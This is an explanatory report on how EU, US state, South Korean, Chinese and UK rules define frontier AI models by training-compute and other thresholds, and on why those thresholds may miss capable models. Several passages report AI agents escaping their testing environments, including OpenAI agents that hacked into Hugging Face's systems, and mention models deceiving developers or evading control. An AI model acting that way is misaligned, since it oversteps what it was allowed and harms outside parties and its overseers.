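*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues for rules on deployment. Developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation for each answer or a better scaffold, and rules that apply once, when training ends, don't account for either. The paper reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and finds that commercial providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen of them. Rules for deployed systems would also apply where the harm happens. For example, a cap on a payment agent's spending directly limits how much it can drain from an account, whatever its benchmark scores.

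Such rules are hard to enforce against people who do not cooperate. Ansari considers none of the twenty methods adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards, and a provider cannot monitor an open model running on someone else's computer. Where monitoring is possible, it can mean examining individual requests, which intrudes on users far more than checking who rented chips for a training run.

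Deployed systems also change so often that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and monitor systems continuously. That seems feasible for a few leading companies but is hard to imagine for every business that connects a model to its email.

The best practical argument for regulating models rather than the systems built on them is that there are far fewer leading models. One evaluation can inform thousands of deployments and can be done before any of them exist. If a model has a dangerous skill, the developer's staff can use it before release and so can anyone who steals the model, and permissions in a consumer app don't restrict either group.

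This approach underrates a model if the test uses a poor scaffold or too small a budget. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using the best scaffold they can find and a budget closer to a rich user's than a typical user's, then retesting when much better scaffolds or much larger budgets become available. A regulator could use the results to decide which models are frontier, and set separate conditions for anyone who lets an agent spend money or contact people, whichever model the agent uses.

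This division works less well when a system reaches the frontier but the model it runs on does not. If 10,000 copies of a middling model could together match the best single agent, no test of one copy would reveal it. The Seoul commitments might cover such a case, because they refer to "models or systems", but the company that assembled the system might not be the one that trained the model. The Navier–Stokes agents finished in under four days, so a regulator that learned of a system like that when it was switched on would have very little time to examine it.

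## Which models do current and proposed laws cover?

Most frontier AI laws regulate models rather than the systems built on them, and they identify those models mainly by training compute. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. In the EU, a developer can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and the European Commission can classify a model below it. The two state laws allow neither, but they impose their strictest duties only on large companies.

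### How a model enters the EU's systemic-risk class

The EU's AI Act covers a broad class of general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those that pose systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", not whether it meets a numerical threshold. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative, much like the one the Seoul signatories adopted.

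Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters the class if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

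A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore still qualify if it matched the leading models on suitable tests. The Act does not name the tests or set a pass mark. A study for the Commission, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes a method based on principal components analysis. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the analysis can reduce many benchmark scores to a few combined ones. The Commission could then compare a new model's combined scores with those of the leading models. Like Epoch AI's index, this method would need benchmarks that the best models have not saturated.

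Until the Commission adopts such a test, compute will decide most cases.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

Under the Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. For example, if a company commits on 1 March to a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that will finish in July, it already knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by mid-March.

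The developer can send arguments against the label with its notification. It must show that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps the label. Under the guidelines, the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. For example, a developer might show that it trained its model inefficiently and that the model performs far below the leading ones. This should be a strong argument because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a model well behind the leaders does not have.

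The word "exceptionally" could become hard to apply as training runs grow. In 2023 very few models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and most of those were near the frontier. Many future models will exceed the threshold while remaining far behind the leading models, and their developers could all make the same argument. The Commission would then have to either grant the exception to much of the class or reject arguments that fit the Act's own definition.

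### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption misses. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. They cover:

- the number of parameters;
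- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training, or a substitute such as its cost, duration or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it can learn new and distinct tasks, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
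- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model;
- the number of registered end users.

All four of Partnership on AI's signs have a counterpart here. Benchmark results correspond to capability, parameters, data and compute to scale, and autonomy and access to tools to direct action. The ability to learn new tasks is the closest match for self-learning, but it is a much weaker criterion. A chatbot that picks up an unfamiliar format from three examples in a prompt has in some sense learned a new task, even though it forgets the format when the conversation ends. If that counts, nearly every modern language model meets the criterion.

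None of the four signs corresponds to the two criteria on users. A model with average abilities could matter because thousands of businesses depend on it, and a serious flaw in it would affect all of them. The European Commission, in a published answer about designation, lists the number of users alongside capabilities, scalability and tools. The EU class can therefore include models that are not frontier models in the ordinary sense.

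Annex XIII does not specify how much weight each criterion carries or how many a model must meet. Recital 111 of the Act calls for an "overall assessment". This lets the Commission deal with models nobody anticipated, but a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP cannot know in advance whether the Commission will designate it.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months, and only with detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. A model could fall well behind the leading models in that time and still be designated, although its developer could then cite that change as a new reason. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, leaving out confidential information.

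Developers of models on the list must evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Releasing a model openly exempts its developer from some of the general duties, but not from these.

### Who answers for a modified model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model might become legally responsible for the result as its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Even the estimated 20% of its compute that DeepSeek used for R1's post-training would fall below the one-third threshold.

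This rule spares thousands of small businesses that adapt open models, but it measures a change by the compute used rather than by its effect. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny amount of compute. The rule also applies to each company separately. If four companies modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, together they would more than double the total compute, but none would reach the threshold.

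Technology's Legal Edge describes another rule, under which a developer's smaller, more efficient version of its own model remains general-purpose if the larger version met the test. This does not by itself put the smaller version in the systemic-risk class.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The official version from 27 July marks no changes in Articles 51 or 52, so the 10^25 presumption, the two-week deadline and the right to contest the label all remain. In August the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the rules.

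### The American figure of 10^26

President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 introduced an American threshold of 10^26 training operations. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its size and partly by whether it could perform, or could easily be modified to perform, tasks that seriously threaten security, public health or safety. Companies had to tell the government about their plans to train such models and the results of their safety tests.

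Until officials wrote detailed technical conditions, the reporting rule used a test that was easier to apply. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. The lower threshold could cover a specialised biology model far from the general frontier. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Later American laws kept only the general threshold.

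California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, defined the models it covered by both compute and cost. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for compute. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill would have let a state agency replace both compute thresholds from 2027.

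SB 1047's cost condition narrowed the class of models it would have covered. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the $100 million minimum. If the price of compute halved, it would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26. The minimum was to be adjusted annually for inflation, but the compute needed to reach it would also have risen automatically as compute became cheaper. Companies would therefore have been spared if their models became cheap to train, whether or not the models became less dangerous.

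The fine-tuning clause shows how hard these definitions are to write. A fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold counted as a "derivative" of the original model, whose developer had to plan for the risks of derivatives. But the definition of a fine-tuned derivative also required a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, an ordinary cheap fine-tune was neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, which was probably a drafting mistake.

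Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

### California's SB 53

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the cost condition. It can therefore cover models that SB 1047 would have left out, but its duties are lighter. It mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

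AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore covered. The definition does not specify whether compute for synthetic data or failed experiments counts, so a developer near the threshold has some discretion over whether to include it.

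A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute on it. Because intended compute counts, the law applies to a company before its training run ends. The definition counts only the developer's own compute, which seems to protect small companies that adapt large open models. A start-up that uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a model originally trained with 2 × 10^26 may have a frontier model, but it has not itself used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

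The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small frontier developer that belongs to a high-revenue group therefore qualifies.

| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model at release | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and outside evaluators' involvement |
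| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

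A revenue test exempts companies that could not afford the paperwork, but also well-funded ones that have not started selling anything. A laboratory could raise $3 billion, train one of the world's best models, use it only for its own research and earn no revenue. SB 53 would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to publish a framework or tell the state about the risks of using the model internally.

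Even the duties of ordinary developers may have little force. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* says the civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply to large frontier developers.

California also has no counterpart to the EU's notification requirement or published list. The transparency report must give a model's release date and supported languages, but not its training compute. Developers calculate that total themselves, and the law doesn't require them to disclose the calculation if they conclude that a model is below the threshold. No official classifies models, so developers have no classification to contest. A dispute would probably reach a court only if the attorney general sued a company for failing to comply with the law.

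Some leading models may fall outside the definition. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, according to a LessWrong post and its replies (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a definition closer to SB 1047's. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A distilled version of such a model also counted, whatever its own compute, if producing it cost more than $5 million. The bill's duties applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

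According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment followed in January 2026, and she signed it in March. It brought the act's definitions into line with California's, removed the cost and distillation clauses, and replaced the test based on spending with one of $500 million in annual revenue.

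Removing the distillation clause excluded more models from the law than any other change. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million would have bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have covered distilled models trained with roughly a fourteenth of the main threshold's compute. Companies often sell smaller, cheaper versions of their best models, and those versions can have far more users than the original. A large developer's distilled model could be a frontier model under the June text, but under the amended text it counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

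The clause would not have imposed duties on every developer that copied a competitor's model. If a start-up had spent $6 million distilling a model from a competitor's outputs, the model would have met the definition, but the duties would not have applied because the start-up had not spent $100 million on training frontier models. In effect, the clause would have covered small models from big developers and models that rich competitors copied from one another.

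Dropping the $100 million cost condition extended coverage to models that exceed 10^26 operations for less than that. Switching from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold moved well-funded laboratories without products out of the strictest category.

The two states' laws still differ. Gluck notes that New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also gives a state office the power to write detailed rules.

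For an outsider, the most useful difference is that New York requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its main owners. They must renew the statement every two years, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list won't name models, but it should show which companies accept that the law applies to them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

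### Illinois adds outside evaluation

Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law with SB 315, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Like the other two laws, SB 315 centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It differs mainly in the checks it requires on developers' safety work.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds that Illinois made third-party evaluation compulsory. New York's bill initially included the same requirement but dropped it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. SB 53 now requires large developers only to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

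Outside evaluation could make models safer and also make a definition more reliable. An evaluator with access to a company's records could check whether it had counted its training compute properly. But a company that has wrongly decided the law does not apply to it will not hire an evaluator.

CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American laws do. The American laws concern catastrophes. In California, for example, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain conduct without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Under EU law, systemic risks can include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

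This difference partly explains the two compute figures. A regulator worried only about the worst catastrophes can justify covering fewer models than a regulator also worried about manipulation, because manipulation does not require the best model available.

### Federal review without a legal definition

No federal statute defines a frontier model. The Trump administration has opposed most state regulation of AI, but CSIS reports that the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 led the administration to consider reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a process to ensure that models with serious security implications were proven safe before release.

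The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary framework. Companies can give the government access to their models before release, and several do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that the government was close to a final framework at the end of July, but that it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model, how the review would work or how voluntary it would really be. Officials can manage without a strict definition as long as only a few companies take part and they all agree on which models to submit. If the review became compulsory, a company that wanted to release a model quickly would have a reason to dispute whether the model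 was covered.

The government has also acted on individual models without defining a class. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Naming models avoids arguments about thresholds, but it only works for models that officials already know about, and it gives other developers little idea of what would lead to the same treatment.

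In October, a draft bill circulating in Congress classified models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, said Anthropic had written the bill. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

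How much that warning matters depends on the rest of the definition. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP could still apply to only a handful of companies if the definition also requires high spending.

### California's move from revenue to research spending

California's AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, combines a compute threshold with a spending threshold. It would amend SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says some duties would apply to every frontier developer, but the strongest would apply only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

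Large developers would have to let state-assigned evaluators work inside their companies. The state's emergency services office could also issue orders to contain a serious incident or obtain information about it.

The spending test is meant to cover laboratories that have no revenue. For example, a start-up that earned nothing last year but spent $300 million on frontier research, half of it on compute for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, is an ordinary frontier developer under SB 53. It would have faced the full set of duties under the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, but since the amendment it faces only the lighter ones. Under AB 1, it would count as a large developer.

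Spending is also harder to check than revenue. Accounting rules define what counts as revenue, but a company must decide for itself how much of a researcher's salary counts as spending on frontier research. A company that spends close to $100 million could stay below that amount by classifying some of its work as product development or safety. The leading developers spend far too much for this to help them, so the problem mainly concerns smaller companies.

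AB 1 also broadens the list of incidents that developers must report. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires actual death, injury or catastrophe, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the incident, White reports. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, it is unclear whether the hack or any other incident of the past year was serious enough to trigger a report.

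SB 27, the bill to limit AI research, has a spending test ten times as high. Lifland and colleagues explain that its main limits would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months. The spending figure includes compute and staff pay, but only for work on models above the compute threshold. A company that spent $900 million on those models and $600 million on smaller ones would not be subject to the limits.

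Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could easily arrange their work to stay below the spending threshold. They also point out that each developer could choose its own method of counting operations, and that a company with several kinds of chips would have more freedom to choose a favorable method.

Both bills still have to pass. The legislature's session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, and SB 27's main limits would start on 1 April. Lifland and colleagues call that timeline "very fast by legislative standards". Legislators may well change the definitions before then.

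### South Korea, China and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of AI systems whose training compute reaches a level set by government decree, which is 10^26 FLOP. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology of the day and be capable of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

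In the EU, a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to belong to the class unless its developer shows otherwise. South Korea treats its threshold as only one of several conditions, so a model can exceed 10^26 FLOP and remain outside the class without its developer having to argue for an exception. Around the time the South Korean law took effect, the government did not think any existing system met all the conditions.

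China has no comparable compute threshold. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. These checks can therefore apply to a modest public chatbot but not to a much stronger model that a company uses only for its own research.

The UK has no statute on frontier AI. The definition its government adopted for the 2023 summit has no legal force, and the AI Security Institute tests leading models with their developers' cooperation.

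### The thresholds compared

| Law or bill | Compute figure | Other tests | Can a developer contest the label? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | High-impact capabilities, or designation using Annex XIII | Yes, when notifying the Commission; after designation, from six months | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None for the interim reporting rule | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
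| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | No | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Above 10^26; no minimum for distilled models | Compute cost above $100 million, or $5 million for distillation; developer's total above $100 million | No | Replaced by the 2026 amendment |
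| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26, including later training | Link to New York; revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1 | 10^25 | Frontier research spending above $100 million a year for the strongest duties | No procedure in SB 53, which it would amend | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 or more | Most advanced technology, and potential for broad and serious harm | No separate procedure, but all the conditions must hold | In force |

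## Do training compute thresholds still find the most capable models?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, counting both pre-training and post-training. Some took much less. The models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A law that applies only above 10^26 FLOP, as California's does, therefore leaves out some models that were among the best in the world when they were released.

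McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Anthropic used. Nobody outside the company can easily check this, because AI laboratories keep their training compute secret from competitors. The claim makes Anthropic look efficient, but it also gives regulators a reason to cover more Claude models, so Anthropic would be unlikely to make it if it were false.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and in a reply to backslashN's LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that the models below that level included Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If so, Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about twelve hours, used less than 10^26 FLOP.

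An estimate on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos's training compute at about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes a cluster of 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of peak 8-bit speed, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. A leading company had several times that many chips in late 2025. However, the calculation shows how much compute Anthropic could have used for Mythos rather than how much it did use, and McCandlish says outside estimates of this kind tend to be too high.

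In March 2025, California's expert report by Bommasani and colleagues listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a frontier model. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Simon Willison quotes, that this was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. So when California passed SB 53 that September, the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold excluded a model that the state's own report had called frontier.

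### What the 10^26 laws miss

A Claude model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train is not a frontier model under SB 53, because it falls below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic does not have to publish the law's transparency report when it releases the model, or tell the state about a critical safety incident involving it. The company would still be a frontier developer if it had trained one model above the threshold. But a competitor whose models were among the most capable would have no duties under the law if none of them exceeded the threshold.

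The immediate loss of information may be small, because leading developers usually publish system cards anyway. But they can stop publishing them or omit whatever they like. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators decide on stronger rules. Frontier models are a bad group to leave out because their risks are the least understood.

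The EU's presumption starts at 10^25 FLOP and would cover the same Claude model. Illinois, California and New York use 10^26. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also uses 10^26.

Proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters have a similar problem. One, Plan A, assumed that companies could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that the disclosure undermines this assumption. With chips that have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and average 40% of it, a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 13,000 chips for 90 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs 25 times as many. Far more organisations can assemble the smaller cluster, so inspectors would have many more sites to monitor.

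### Why a model can do more with less training compute

McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms, meaning changes in a model's design or training that get more out of each operation. Such gains may have become large. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pre-training loss, or error in predicting text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025.

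More compute alone could hardly have caused this. Under the simple scaling law described earlier, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by about a tenth, so a sevenfold faster fall requires seven times as many tenfold increases each year. If OpenAI's training runs had been growing fourfold a year, they would have had to start growing by 4^7, or more than 16,000-fold, which would take more chips than any company can buy. However, the loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, so some of the improvement may come from training on more or better code, and the models might have improved less at predicting other kinds of text.

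*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws that helped to justify compute thresholds. American laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but the total does not show how much the model gained from them. Heim and Koessler thought post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If so, a model with good post-training and a total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP could match one with only pre-training that used 1.5 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

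Extra computation for each answer can also make up for a smaller training run. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Neither the EU's threshold nor the one in President Biden's order counted this extra computation.

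Distillation has a similar effect, because the teacher model's training compute usually isn't counted in the student's total. For these reasons, developers can build highly capable models below a given training compute threshold.

The price of using AI has also fallen quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Some scores became cheaper much faster. The cost of getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell more than 80-fold a year, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

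These prices show how soon an ability that was expensive at the frontier becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to use. But they are prices for running a model, and they partly reflect cheaper chips, so the training compute behind a score did not necessarily fall 13-fold too.

Compute still matters. McCandlish called it an essential basis for AI research, and a better algorithm usually helps a large training run as well as a small one. Among models that one company trains in the same month with the same methods, the one with the most compute will probably be the best. Compute predicts capability much less well across companies with different methods, or across models from different years. A legal threshold applies one number to every company until somebody changes it, so it depends on those weaker comparisons. McCandlish also expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which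 could make models improve faster even if training runs hardly grow.

### The growing number of models above the threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are not at the frontier. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. The first was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Maldonado cites a forecast from Epoch AI in which about 30 notable models will have passed that level by 2027, and more than 200 will have done so by 2030.

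The number of models above a fixed threshold can rise this fast because less advanced developers soon reach the level that only the leaders had reached before. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year throughout the industry, a developer whose largest run is a tenth the size of the leader's will cross any fixed threshold about a year and a half after the leader. One whose run is a hundredth the size will cross it after about three years. Many more companies are in these positions than in the lead. Each company may also release several models a year once it has enough chips to exceed the threshold.

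These projections depend on how fast training runs grow. If runs grew only threefold a year, the developer at a hundredth of the leader's scale would take more than four years to reach the leader's current scale. The projections also need a starting count, which depends heavily on outside estimates. If outsiders have overestimated the training compute of Anthropic or other companies, they may have counted models, including some Claude models, that never reached 10^26, and the projected numbers could be too high. The numbers could also be too high if developers find that better algorithms are a cheaper way to improve models than ever larger runs.

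A few large developers could account for many of the two hundred covered models, and those developers can afford the paperwork. A bigger problem is that the label would become less informative. A list of two hundred models would be little help to an official deciding which to examine first, especially if some of the best models were missing from it.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, explains that legislators anticipated that more developers could come within the law as computing improved, and therefore required the state to review its definitions every year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Because of Anthropic's disclosure, the reviewers will also have to deal with the opposite problem.

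### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's new law, SB 53, and many others then asked why the law had not covered the incident.

According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the regulations because they relied only on a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. They probably meant the threshold for how serious an incident must be, since a hack that hurt nobody would not normally qualify.

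Both explanations could be true. A developer has to report an incident only if it is critical and involves a frontier model, so if either condition isn't met, the developer doesn't have to report it.

The second explanation has better evidence. McCandlish also said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so it is unclear how he could be sure that OpenAI's models were below the threshold. Wiener's complaint also supports the second explanation. He told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, but that bill also started at 10^26 FLOP and additionally required a compute cost of more than $100 million. If OpenAI's models had been too small for SB 53, they would almost certainly have been too small for SB 1047.

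California's recommendations of November 2026 address both possible gaps. The Governor's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. It calls for broader incident reporting and for baseline standards that apply to all AI companies.

What legislators should change depends on why OpenAI did not have to report the incident. If the only reason was that the incident was not serious enough, a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or no threshold at all, would not have required a report. If the models were also trained with too little compute, a broader list of incidents would not have been enough by itself. AB 1 would both lower the threshold and broaden the list, so it would not matter which explanation was right.

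### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. If Anthropic does train more efficiently than they do, many of its models will fall between 10^25 and 10^26, while comparable models from other companies will already be above 10^26. Lowering the threshold would then add Claude models to the frontier class but few of the best models from competitors.

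David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected to the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about a hundred times below the level of leading models, roughly 10^27 FLOP. The rules would apply to smaller companies and independent developers whose models were much less capable. Richer companies could absorb the cost more easily, so the rules might help them against their competitors.

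Sacks's comparison may be right for the largest models, since the outside estimate for Mythos is also about 10^27, but it is misleading for the frontier as a whole. If a frontier Claude model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then 10^25 is only a fifth of what it used. A threshold meant to include every frontier model has to be lower than the smallest training run that can produce one. The size of the largest run matters here only as a sign of how much companies can afford.

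His concern about smaller companies is more serious. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and would cost about half that by late 2026 if the price trend they cite continues. Staff and experiments cost extra, but plenty of start-ups could afford such a run. If complying with a law cost every company $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 20% for one with $10 million.

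Exempting small companies from the expensive duties would remove most of this burden. California's legislators took that approach with SB 53, when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Under AB 1's spending test, a start-up that spent $10 million in total could cross 10^25 FLOP without having to let state evaluators into its offices. Anthropic's proposal also applies only to large developers.

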